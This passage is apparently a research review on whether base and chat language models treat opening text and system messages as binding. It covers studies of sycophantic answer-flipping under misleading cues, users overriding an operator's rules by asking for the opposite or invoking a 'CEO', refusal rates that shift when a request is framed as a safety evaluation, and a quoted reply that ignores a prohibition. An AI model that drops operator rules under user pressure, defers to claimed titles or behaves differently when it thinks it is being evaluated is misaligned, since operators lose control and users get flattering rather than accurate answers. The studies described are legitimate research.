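A thousand disputes may still be enough to learn from. Anyone who read them all could estimate how often the later order wins to within about three percentage points, and the abstract data that Jiang and colleagues used made a difference even at 0.1% of the total. But real disputes don't look alike. A beginner asks for English on a French-only thread, Dana asks for a link to a shop, and a customer demands a refund that company policy forbids. Unless a model recognises these as the same kind of case, it has only a handful of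 examples of each, and it may well fall back on a more familiar pattern, such as a correction replacing what came before.

### Evidence and command

Suppose that the later order wins 90% of the thousand disputes. Of the million pages, 949,150 then comply with their rule and 50,850 don't, so the rule alone gives odds of about 19 to 1 that the text will comply. A request for the opposite appears on 100 of the compliant pages and 900 of the others, which makes it proportionally 168 times as common on pages that break their rule. A model that predicts these pages well therefore has to divide the odds by 168 when it sees such a request, which leaves them at about 1 to 9.

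This model uses the opening rule as evidence about what the page will contain, and later evidence can outweigh it. Such evidence doesn't weaken a command. The passenger's question about snow may make a careless employee more likely to discuss the weather, but it doesn't make the airline's ban any less binding.

CTRL's product ratings are an even clearer case of opening text being evidence about what follows. "Rating: 1.0" makes a complaint likely because the reviewer's dislike of the product led to both the number and the words, not because anyone wrote the complaint to obey the rating.

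CTRL can also make the inference in reverse, from a text to its likely source:

p(*c* | *x*) ∝ p(*x* | *c*) × p(*c*)

Given the sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", CTRL ranks Reddit's legal advice community as the most likely source. Keskar and colleagues warn that these rankings are "a descriptive tool" and do not support claims about what is right or true. The same caution applies to a model trained on forum notices. It learns what people tend to write under a notice, which may not be what the notice requires.

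A header can therefore be strong evidence about a document without acting as a command. In some data, though, treating it as evidence would lead to the same behaviour as treating it as a command. If the text followed the opening rule 95% of the time after a contrary request, as often as it did without one, the request would be no evidence about whether the text would follow the rule. A model that predicted those pages well would keep to the rule when someone objected, just as if it were following an order. To learn this from prediction alone, it would need enough pages on which someone asked for the opposite and usually didn't get it.

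## What do base models do with rules placed at the top of a text?

Researchers have put rules at the top of base models' input since at least 2021, because it was the quickest way to make a chatbot from a model that only continues documents. Their prompts were plain text, much like the framing text in pretraining data. But the researchers mostly wanted good answers, so they seldom checked whether a model followed the rules, and they hardly ever checked what it did when a user tried to get it to break them.

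### The first assistant prompts

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) introduced Gopher, a large base model from DeepMind. When the researchers typed "What am I thinking?" with nothing before it, Gopher produced a first-person story, something like a blog post, and a list of existential questions. They then wrote a prompt that described Gopher's role and began a conversation between Gopher and a fictional user. With this prompt, Gopher answered eight consecutive questions about cells and bacteria, making some mistakes but staying on topic. The researchers trained a second version on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, but in 1,400 ratings people showed no preference for it over the prompted one.

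DeepMind later adapted the prompt for a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives part of the wording, including "Sparrow was built to be respectful, polite and inclusive." This sentence describes a character and gives no orders, so it reads more like a stage direction than an airline's system message. The DeepMind papers don't test whether a base model responds better to that form than to "Be respectful".

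The prompt seemed to affect how Gopher behaved. Larger versions of the model wrote more toxic continuations than smaller ones without the prompt, but with it, toxicity fell slightly as the models grew, except after the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models may take better account of the prompt, including its words about being respectful. They also cite *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), which found that a prompt alone kept toxicity from rising with size and turned a base model into an interesting but unreliable assistant.

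It's hard to credit the rules for this, because Gopher's prompt also included sample exchanges. Some samples in Sparrow's prompt show the assistant declining to answer, but according to the Sparrow paper, Askell's prompt had no such refusals, so they can't be the whole explanation. A polite sample conversation might by itself make the next reply polite.

One early result looks a little like a conflict case. In an automated attack, Gopher generated messages designed to provoke a prompted version of itself. The prompted version occasionally mentioned a prohibition in its instructions and then broke it. One reply began "[Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues.]" The rule clearly affected this reply even though the model broke it, since the model could hardly have written that line without the rule.

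The word "your" is odd, because the prohibition came from the prompt, not the user. Perhaps the model was treating both as one person who had asked for one thing and now wanted another. In that case, the later request would normally override the earlier one, and breaking the rule would be a reasonable continuation. A single bracketed sentence is weak evidence for this, though, and Rae and colleagues don't report how many such replies there were.

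### What the rules add to the examples

Sample exchanges can turn a base model into a passable assistant without any rules. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, put about nine sample questions and answers before each request to a base Llama 2 model. As judged by GPT-4, the model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 78.4% of the time, up from 11.4% without the samples.

Han also asked the base model for a brutal roast with swearing. One reply was "Sorry, I'm not allowed to use swear words in my responses", although nothing in the input forbade swearing. The model seems to have inferred a prohibition from the samples, which included ChatGPT turning down two vaguely similar requests. Another reply to the same request insulted the user, so the model did not apply the inferred rule consistently.

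Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, combined rules with examples in a prompt called URIAL. The prompt opens with instructions to be helpful, honest, polite and harmless, adapted from Meta's system message for the chat version of Llama 2. Three carefully written exchanges follow, and the whole prompt is only 1,011 tokens long. On a five-point scale, a base Mistral model with URIAL averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own chat version.

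The smaller Llama 2 base model's safety score was 1.97 with ordinary examples and 4.29 with URIAL, which adds rules at the top and also rewrites the examples. One of the rewritten examples is a tactful answer to someone who wants to torture a friend. Because the rules and the examples both changed, this comparison doesn't show how much the rules contributed. When Lin and colleagues kept the same rules and went from three examples to eight, the score rose again, to 4.97, so examples can raise safety without any change to the rules.

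Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. At each position in chat models' replies, they checked which token the base model would have ranked first given the same preceding text. It matched the chat model's choice 77.7% of the time on average. This supports the idea that a base model already has most of what an assistant needs, but it is little evidence of whom the model obeys. "Cannot" and "sorry" were among the tokens that post-training changed most. If a passenger asks about snow, one such word may decide whether the chatbot follows the airline or the passenger, so two models could agree on nearly every token and still obey different people.

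In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of the rules and the examples separately. They gave a base Mistral model every subset of URIAL's three examples, with and without the rules, and scored its answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Adding the rules made no significant difference to either turn. Adding examples improved the first answer. The settings for choosing each token also mattered. With URIAL's settings, the base model scored 6.61 with no prompt and 7.00 with URIAL's prompt.

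Of these studies, only this one isolates the opening instructions, and its result is some evidence against the idea that base models treat such text as binding. But MT-Bench measures the quality of answers, not obedience. Rules such as "be helpful and honest" describe what a good answer would contain anyway, so adding them would have little effect even on a perfectly obedient model. A fairer test would use an arbitrary rule, such as answering only in questions, and count how often the model followed it.

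The second-turn scores help show whether a base model keeps following opening text as a conversation continues. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the March 2023 chat version scored about 9 on both. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the second answers were poor because URIAL's examples all stop after one exchange. When they extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of a Llama 3.1 base model rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The rules at the top were supposed to cover the whole conversation, but apparently the model also needed an example of a second turn.

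### Do base models give in less easily than chat models?

An operator needs a model that doesn't give in whenever a user pressures it. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of five models on multiple-choice questions. They asked each question plainly and then with a misleading cue, such as a user who says "I think the answer is C" or a fake earlier turn in which the assistant chose C. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

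In four of the five families, the base model flipped only 0.2% to 3.9% as many times as the chat model. The base version of Llama flipped 11 times and the chat version about 5,950. These are ratios of counts, however, and the base models got far fewer questions right to begin with, which left them fewer chances to flip. Gupta and colleagues also list how often each model held on to its right answer, which allows a fairer comparison:

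| Model | Base: flipped / held | Base: share flipped | Chat: flipped / held | Chat: share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 3,162 | 0.3% | 5,953 / 6,733 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 / 3,925 | 1.6% | 5,222 / 11,236 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 / 1,342 | 6.6% | 5,626 / 5,664 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 / 3,427 | 7.6% | 7,146 / 3,900 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 / 4,668 | 54% | 3,677 / 11,906 | 24% |

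The shares exclude cases where the cue moved the model to a third answer. By this measure, the first four base models flipped 1% to 13% as often as their chat versions. The gap is smaller than in the raw counts but still very large.

For OLMo 2, the researchers could also test the stages in between. The flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model (with third answers included in the total) to 57.7% after training on example conversations, the first step of post-training. So this model, at least, seems to start giving in early in post-training.

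The base models may not have understood the prompts. Gupta and colleagues used the chat model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, so that both versions received identical input. This implies that the base models also received the chat format's role markers. These markers are part of post-training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so they may mean little to a base model. Gupta and colleagues also report that the base models other than Qwen's rarely gave a readable answer letter when the cue was a misleading argument.

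A model that can't do the task can easily be mistaken for one that resists the cue. Suppose a model answers A to every question. When A is correct, the model will be right with or without the cue, so the study will count it as having resisted the cue.

The published counts give some reason to suspect that the base models kept giving the same letter. On the smallest set of questions, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each held their answer exactly 81 times and never flipped. Four different models would be unlikely to know exactly the same number of answers, but they could easily tie if all four kept giving the same letter. 81 also wasn't the maximum, since one chat model held its answer 88 times. This inference rests on a small part of the data and doesn't show that the other results have the same cause, but it makes "base models resist misleading cues" too strong a reading.

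### The Qwen exception

Qwen 2.5 reverses the pattern, with its base model flipping more than its chat model. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. That might explain the exception, although the study couldn't test it. The explanation fits the concern that recent base models have already learned from chat-era text. The Qwen base model also produced far more usable answers than the other four, as one would expect if its training data included more text in the chat format.

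The exception, the Qwen base model, varied widely by cue. Among cases where it either flipped or held, it flipped 95% of the time after a fake earlier answer from the assistant, but only 25% of the time after a suggestion from the user. Next-word prediction rewards consistency with earlier text, which could benefit an operator if that text was a rule. But the fake turn was an example of the assistant answering, not an instruction, and the result comes from one unusual model.

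### A signal that is present but weak

A cue can affect a model's internal activity without changing its output. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the base models' internal activity which questions would make the corresponding chat model flip. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a user suggested an answer, the average score for the four families other than Qwen was 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the same questions without the suggestion. For the other five cues they compared, the average scores were 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it.

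The explicit suggestion, the only cue that resembled an instruction, had the clearest effect on the base models. This weakly supports the hypothesis. It suggests that pretraining teaches a model to recognize when someone states what the answer should be, though it doesn't show that the model's response depends on who stated it.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found which attention heads in Llama 3.1 carry a stated opinion. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they ran the model with and without a stated wrong answer, copied the head's output from the run without it into the run with it, and measured how far the model moved back towards the right answer. Seven of the ten heads that mattered most were the same in the base and chat versions. The chat model's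 top ten had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model.

The mechanism can exist in a base model and still be too weak to change most answers, because a model switches only if the suggestion's effect is greater than its existing tendency toward the right answer. This could explain why the Llama base model tested by Gupta and colleagues almost never followed a suggestion. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the base model changed its answer in 2 cases and kept it in 410, while the chat version changed its answer in 896 and kept it in 1,752.

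Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer's lead over the suggested one varies evenly from 2 to 10 units across the questions. A push of 2.2 units toward the suggested answer changes the model's answer on 2.5% of them, and a push of 4.4 units changes it on 30%. Post-training could therefore make these changes twelve times as common by doubling the strength of existing heads.

The two studies also used different prompts and questions. Chen and colleagues gave the base model plain text, with "The answer is (B)." placed just before it had to answer. They kept only questions on which a wrong suggestion changed the model's preferred answer, so the comparison shows how the base model gives in, not how often. The Llama base model might well change its answer more often on plain text than it did in the other study.

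Chen and colleagues dropped the phrase "I believe" because, they argue, it presumes a stable convention about who "I" and "you" are, and post-training installs this convention. If they are right, a base model lacks something that an operator's authority depends on. It can represent that the text contains a claim or a request, but it may not consistently represent who is making it.

### One sentence at the top, two opposite effects

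An operator's message comes before the question, unlike misleading cues, which usually come with it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave the base and chat versions of OLMo 3 requests ranging from summarising *Pride and Prejudice* to writing malware. An opening sentence described each request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as sent by a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

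| Opening sentence | Base model refused | Chat model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25.7% | 59.3% |
| Live user | 36.4% | 55.0% |
| Standalone request | 25.7% | 47.5% |

The base model refused 10.7 points less often under the evaluation sentence than under the live-user one, while the chat model refused 4.3 points more often. The opening sentence changed what the base model wrote even though it contained no rule, which is evidence of a framing effect in the broad sense. Because the two models shifted in opposite directions, a chat model's behaviour may be a poor guide to what its base model had learned.

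The pilot used only 20 requests, although the researchers reworded each one and sampled many replies. If the sentence made no difference, a gap as large as the base model's would arise by chance about 1% of the time. A gap as large as the chat model's would arise about 14% of the time, so the chat model's shift could easily be noise.

The labels are also uncertain, because a second judge model barely agreed with the first about which of the base model's replies were harmful. Many of those replies weren't really answers. Under the evaluation sentence, 30% continued the prompt as though it were a template, and another 18% were off topic. Burnat and Davidson deliberately varied only the context and kept the speaker and the priority of the request the same, so their result can't show whether a base model ranks one speaker above another.

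### The conflict test that is missing

None of these studies gives a base model two conflicting instructions from sources of different rank. Gupta and colleagues come close by having a user push for a wrong answer, but the user is contradicting the model's own knowledge, not another instruction. A model that keeps its correct answer about chemistry may still drop an airline's rule when a passenger complains.

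The missing experiment would need no training and no chat format. It could use the genres that supposedly teach operator authority and stop the text just where the performer has to respond. On the language-learning forum, the text would end after the name of the next person to reply. The researcher would then let the model continue and record the language. These versions would separate the possible explanations:

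| First instruction | Later instruction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | How often replies are in French anyway |
| Moderators: French only | None | The framing effect |
| None | Beginner: English, please | The effect of the request alone |
| Moderators: French only | Beginner: English, please | Precedence |
| Moderators: English only | Beginner: French, please | Precedence with the languages swapped |
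| Beginner: French, please | Same beginner: English, please | What order does when rank is equal |
| Beginner: English, please | Moderators: French only | Whether rank still matters when the moderators come last |

The fourth and sixth rows matter most. They have the same languages in the same order, and differ in who gave the first instruction:

effect of source = P(French | moderators asked first) − P(French | the beginner asked first)

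If the model replies in French 4% of the time in both cases, it is just following the latest request. If it does so 60% of the time after the moderators' notice and 4% after an ordinary earlier request, the notice has some authority that the ordinary request lacks. The wording of the two should be as similar as possible, since "French only" sounds firmer than "French, please". A few versions should give the beginner the firmer phrase.

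The same design works in other genres. A play can open with the direction that Marta answers only in questions, have the traveller beg for a plain answer, and stop after Marta's name. An interview can begin with an instruction not to explain any question, have the respondent ask for an explanation, and stop after the word "Interviewer". Some texts should continue for ten exchanges, because a rule that the model follows only in its first reply would be of little use to an operator. Each genre would need about four hundred different texts, rather than twenty, to bring the margin of error down to about five percentage points.

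Base models trained on crawls from before ChatGPT would be the best subjects, with a newer one for comparison.

In such a test, Marta would probably keep to her direction, because playwrights make speeches fit the directions. Forum members would probably help the beginner, unless moderators had deleted most such replies from the forums in the training data. The interviewer's behavior is harder to predict because interview transcripts rarely include the instructions. If the results differed this much by genre, a base model would have learned how people behave in plays, forums and interviews, but not a general rule that the person who wrote the top of the page has authority over whoever speaks next.

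## Do chat models obey rank stated in words more than the system role?

An airline's system message might bar its chatbot from answering questions about snow in Denver. A passenger could ask anyway, or could add that the airline's chief executive requires an answer. The ban gets its rank from the role marking on the system message, which ordinary documents don't contain. The passenger states the executive's rank in words, and ordinary documents often mention chief executives. If pretraining teaches a model whom to obey, stated rank might therefore work better than the system role.

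Chat models defer to rank stated in words less than Geng and colleagues' experiment suggests. The experiment changed more than the way rank was expressed, and accounting for the other changes removes some of the apparent deference. Geng and colleagues concluded that models obey stated rank more than the system role, and later papers repeat that finding.

### How little the system message achieved with models from 2024

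Six chat models, all released in 2024, answered the 1,200 conflict prompts. The table gives percentages for the short prompts. The first column of figures shows how often a model followed an instruction that nothing contradicted. The others show precedence when the user's message contradicted the system message, with and without the added sentence "You must always follow this constraint."

| Model | No conflict | System message, plain | System message, emphasised |
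|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

The models could follow these instructions, but mostly dropped them when the user asked for the opposite. They seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of replies, and Qwen mentioned it in 0.1%.

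The user's message also had the advantage of containing the task ("Write a blog post about a trip to Japan") along with the competing instruction. In one variant, Geng and colleagues repeated the task in the system message. Precedence rose to 54.2% for GPT-4o-mini but fell for the other five models (to 4.9% for Llama 3.1 70B), so the missing task doesn't explain the system message's weakness.

Emphasis helped every model on the short prompts, but only slightly for the smallest. "You must always follow this constraint" makes an instruction sound firmer without stating that it outranks the user's. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for attention heads that gave the user's instruction more influence than the system message's. Adding the emphatic sentence barely changed the pattern.

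IHEval is a benchmark of conflicts among system messages, users, earlier conversation and tool outputs. When the prompt stated the ranking of messages outright, the overall score fell from 42.8 to 40.7 for Qwen 2.5 32B, from 29.1 to 25.4 for the 14B version and from 19.8 to 14.8 for the 7B version. It rose from 11.4 to 14.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. For these models, at least, a general statement that system messages come first was not enough to make them follow the ranking reliably.

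### A chief executive, a journal and a survey

To test rank stated in words, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, after the task, and attributed them to sources of different standing:

- **Authority.** "CEO requires" introduced one instruction and "Intern requires" the other.
- **Expertise.** A peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* recommended one, and a personal blog post the other.
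- **Consensus.** Over 90% of professionals in a survey reported doing one, and a single participant reported doing the other.

They ran these prompts on three of the six models and computed the adherence ratio, R1 / (R1 + R2), which leaves out replies that satisfied neither instruction. The figures are percentages.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over one person |
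|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Every social cue had more influence than the system role in every model. Geng and colleagues infer, from evidence they call preliminary, that pretraining is responsible. Social hierarchies appear throughout the text that models learn from, whereas developers introduce the system and user roles mainly in post-training. On this view, a model already tends to favour the chief executive before post-training, and the new roles never become as influential.

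### What a model that ignores rank would score

The columns of that table don't have the same neutral point. The extended version of the paper confirms that in the social prompts, each instruction came first half the time and had the higher rank half the time. For any one order of the two instructions, a model that ignores rank follows only the first in some share *a* of its replies and only the second in some share *b*. R1 is *a* and R2 is *b* when the first instruction has the higher rank, and the values swap when the second does. Over both cases the two rates are equal, so the ratio is 50% whatever the model's preferences about order or content.

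The system message, by contrast, always came before the user's. A model that ignores roles and follows the latest message would score 0% in that column, and one that follows the earliest would score 100%. The first model's score would rise to 50% on the social prompts, even though it would still be following the latest message regardless of rank.

Most of Qwen's rise from 14.4% to 54.0% when a chief executive is mentioned may be of this kind. The higher score is only four points above the 50% that a model indifferent to rank would get.

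The distance from 50% can be turned into a more natural quantity. Suppose that in a share *d* of the counted replies the model follows the higher-ranked instruction because of its rank, and that it ignores rank in the rest, which therefore split evenly:

adherence = *d* + (1 − *d*) / 2, so *d* = 2 × adherence − 1

A negative *d* means the lower-ranked source had the advantage. The next table gives *d* and the adherence ratios for each social cue. Geng and colleagues report the ratios separately for the two orders.

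| Model and cue | One order | Other order | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, authority | 54.2 | 53.9 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, expertise | 53.6 | 61.0 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, consensus | 64.1 | 67.5 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, authority | 41.4 | 23.3 | −35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expertise | 43.6 | 30.0 | −26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consensus | 85.8 | 38.2 | 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, authority | 72.2 | 67.7 | 40 |
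| GPT-4o-mini, expertise | 73.1 | 73.3 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, consensus | 88.0 | 67.7 | 56 |

GPT-4o-mini defers to all three cues. Qwen defers to the majority, and slightly to the journal. Its deference to the chief executive is close to the margin of error. That margin is two or three points on the adherence ratio, assuming each cue had 2,400 prompts (four versions of each of 600 combinations of task and constraint).

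Contrary to the theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the intern over the chief executive and the blog over *Nature* in both orders. Its figures of 32.4% and 36.8% count as a success for social rank only because its figure for the system role was lower, at 23.6%. Its result for consensus depends heavily on order. The paper's text gives 75.6% and 30.8% for the two orders, which average 53.2%, but the published average of 62.0% matches only the figures in the paper's table.

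Zeng and colleagues ran the same kinds of prompt on Qwen 2.5 7B and both Llama models. They report only R1, so the neutral point falls further below 50% the more often a model satisfied neither instruction. But R1 and R2 can't add up to more than 100%, so an R1 above 50% must be larger than R2. If the orders were balanced here too, eight of their eighteen results show real deference. All eight come from the Llama models, and six come from the longer, more detailed prompts, where the 70B model followed the chief executive in 60.8% of replies.

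Qwen's R1 ranged from 31.2% to 47.0%, which doesn't show whether the model deferred. On the short prompts, for example, it followed the chief executive alone 34.2% of the time. With the earlier study's adherence ratio of 54.0%, this implies that it followed the intern alone about 29% of the time and neither in the remaining 37%.

So some chat models do defer to rank stated in words. To tell from these figures whether they defer to it more than to the system role, we would also need to know how the models treat two messages of equal rank.

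Another problem with the inference about pretraining is that every model in the experiment had been post-trained, and none of these studies tested the prompts on a base model. GPT-4o-mini scored highest for the system role and for all three social cues. Geng and colleagues attribute its relatively good handling of system messages to OpenAI's training on ranked instructions. That training might also have taught it to respond to any sign of rank, which would make its deference to the chief executive partly a product of post-training, but three models are too few to tell.

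### Varying position, role and label separately

Laddha and colleagues made the missing comparison in an October 2026 study that introduced a benchmark called WhoWins. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five conflicting instructions. In one, the model has to produce a coverage report, which shows how much of a program its tests exercise. The repository's configuration specifies one tool for measuring coverage, and a note saved from an earlier session specifies another. The researchers keep the wording of each instruction fixed while changing where it appears, which role its message has and how many messages there are. Ordinary code, rather than another language model, checks which instruction the reply followed.

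They tested 14 models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). The gpt-oss models always reason. This gave 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies. As in the adherence ratio, the percentages leave out replies that followed none of the instructions.

Putting the two instructions in the same message or in separate ones strongly affected which one models followed. When the user's instruction and a saved note were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time and favored the later one in 16 of the 26 configurations. Geng and colleagues put their social cues in one message and their system and user instructions in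 two, so their comparison changed the number of messages as well as how rank was expressed.

The one-message effect is surprisingly strong. A model that had learned from corrections in forum posts to follow the latest instruction should have followed the second line, but even inside the system message, the second of two lines won only 11% to 36% of the time. The first line won whichever source it came from, so the models' preference for it isn't respect for an operator.

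Order mattered much less when Geng and colleagues attributed the conflicting instructions to the chief executive and the intern. Qwen 2.5 scored 54.2% in one order and 53.9% in the other. Order might have mattered less because the social prompts give the task before the two instructions, whereas the one-message prompts in WhoWins end with the task. The models and the kinds of instruction also differ between the studies.

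### The same words in two roles

To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues sent a line headed "Operator policy for this deployment" or "Repository configuration for this workspace" in either a real system message or a user message, keeping the heading in both. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, and the line came first, models followed it over the competing instruction less often in the system message than in the user message. This was true in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

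This result alone can't show that the system role itself makes a policy less effective, because the chat formats also place the descriptions of the available tools in the system or developer message. Moving the policy there puts it next to those descriptions, and the comparison can't separate the two changes. In the formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the system role didn't lower the line's success in any configuration. It is safer to conclude only that the system role failed to protect a policy when tools were involved, perhaps more because of the prompt's layout than because of authority.

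The gpt-oss models behaved differently. OpenAI trained them to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. The operator's line goes in the developer message. Putting it there lowered its success by 11 to 14 points in tool and file tasks, but raised it by 11 to 14 points in formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 points in tasks about the order of steps or whether to refuse an action.

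When the line came last, it won about 88% of the time in the developer message and 54% to 63% of the time as user text labelled "Operator policy". When neither source was the operator, the later line won 51% to 58% of the time on these models. The label therefore seems to have had little effect and the role a large one. Geng and colleagues concluded the opposite about words and roles, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of trials weren't the same.

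Training is the obvious explanation for gpt-oss's results, but the comparison covers only two models, gpt-oss and Qwen, which also differed in chat format and in the software that ran them. Their deference also weakened when the researchers embedded the instructions in realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. The operator's line, which came first, then won 15 to 30 points less often.

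### Numbered priorities

Laddha and colleagues also tested a more explicit way to state rank, by numbering the instructions. They wrote in the system message that lower priority numbers take precedence, then sent two conflicting instructions as user messages, each with a number from 1 to 6. They varied which instruction had the lower number and whether that instruction came first, so a model that ignored the numbers would follow the rule about half the time.

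The table compares this with the system role for eight of the 26 configurations. The second column shows how often the operator's line, placed first in the system message, beat a later line from the user, a tool or a saved note. The third shows how often an earlier line from one of those sources beat a later one, which roughly indicates how much being early helps without the operator's role or label. The comparison is inexact because the task could come before or between those lines, while the operator's line always came first.

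| Configuration | Operator's line first | Other source's line first | Numbered rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, no thinking | 9% | 21% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 8B, no thinking | 7% | 16% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 14B, thinking | 17% | 19% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, no thinking | 42% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, thinking | 35% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, thinking | 37% | 33% | 95% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 63% | 42% | 92% |
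| gpt-oss 120B | 76% | 49% | 94% |

Only gpt-oss gave the operator a clear advantage over other early speakers. In the Qwen models, being the operator raised the score by at most a few points, and in the smaller ones it lowered the score. A low score for the system role, such as Qwen 2.5's 14.4%, may therefore reflect a preference for whoever wrote last rather than a bias against system messages.

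All but the smallest of these eight models followed numbered priorities at rates well above chance, and the best nearly always did. Thinking helped a lot, raising Qwen 3.5 122B from 76% to 95%. For operators, numbering instructions therefore works much better than relying on the system role.

These results are still not a guarantee. If replies that followed neither instruction count as failures, Qwen 3.5 27B with thinking drops from 99% to 87%, and no configuration reaches 95%. The operator's success rate on gpt-oss also falls, to 51% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller.

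Success here isn't evidence of a prior for operator authority, because the ranking was written into the input. The experiment also had no user who contested the rule. A user who wrote "ignore the priority numbers" would test whether the model defers to the person who set them.

It is unclear why numbering the instructions worked when stating a ranking of messages had failed on IHEval. Both the models and the tasks differed. The Qwen 3.5 models are considerably newer than Qwen 2.5. A numbered instruction also includes its own rank, whereas a model told that system messages outrank user messages still has to work out which message each instruction came from.

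### Believing a source and obeying one

Rank stated in words can also affect what a model accepts as true. Laddha and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" supported wrong answers to trivia questions. In seven of eight models, including Qwen 3.5 27B and gpt-oss 20B, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers.

This is strong deference, but trusting a source about a fact isn't the same as obeying it. The airline's ban on discussing the weather isn't a factual claim about Denver, so a chatbot could believe everything the airline tells it and still answer the passenger.

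Only one of the three social cues that Geng and colleagues used contains an order. The chief executive "requires" something, while the journal recommends it and the surveyed professionals report doing it. In all three models, the chief executive had the least influence and the survey had the most. If the models had learned a general respect for people entitled to give orders, the chief executive should have had the most. Following the majority makes sense if a model treats the survey as evidence of what a good blog post looks like, which requires no notion of authority.

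Even the title "chief executive" is an ambiguous cue. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) points out that people in a formal hierarchy expect those above them to be more skilled as well as entitled to deference. A model that favours the chief executive's instruction might therefore be responding to authority or to presumed skill. One way to separate the two would be to give the model conflicting instructions from a supervisor with no expertise and an expert with no right to give orders, in a task where the supervisor's instruction is clearly arbitrary.

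The social prompts also don't put the user in conflict with anyone. The user writes the whole message and quotes both the chief executive and the intern without expressing a preference. Following the chief executive is then a guess about what the user wants, since someone who works for a company normally wants to satisfy the boss. The airline's chatbot, by contrast, has to disappoint the user to follow an operator who isn't in the conversation.

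Deference to titles could even weaken an operator's position, because anyone can type a title. Geng and colleagues warn that social cues might compete with a developer's safety instructions. If a passenger writes that the chief executive requires a weather report, a model that defers much more to titles than to roles might provide one. Their experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because the social cues never competed with a system message. A test would need four versions of each conflict: with a title on the system message's instruction, on the user's, on both, and on neither. That would show how much a title affects whether the model follows each instruction, and whether the system role still has any effect when the user claims to speak for the boss.

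## Why does what models learn from framing text not carry over to system messages?

Newer chat models usually follow the system message over the user. The 32 model configurations that McCauley and colleagues tested did so in an average of 84.6% of conflicts. But developers now train models specifically to do this. Four of the six models from 2024 that Geng and colleagues tested followed the system message in about a fifth of conflicts or fewer. If pretraining had taught those models to treat opening text as binding, something kept them from applying that to the operator's instructions.

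There are four main explanations, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The role marker is new, and nothing ties it to familiar genres | Explaining the marker in familiar words should raise precedence without any training |
| Framing text teaches a framing effect but hardly any precedence | Even in a familiar genre, a base model should drop the rule when someone objects |
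| Models use position as a substitute for role | An instruction should weaken as it moves away from the start, even with the same marker |
| Post-training mostly rewards answering the latest request | A rule should win when it is in the latest message, and models should get worse at keeping standing rules during post-training |

### A marker with no history

Forum users can recognise a moderator's notice by cues such as a "Rules" heading and a name that regulars know. A system message instead has a role marker, which first appears in post-training. The model may retain what it learned about notices but not apply it to system messages, because it learned to associate it with different cues. Similarly, a new employee may respect managers without knowing that a green badge means "manager".

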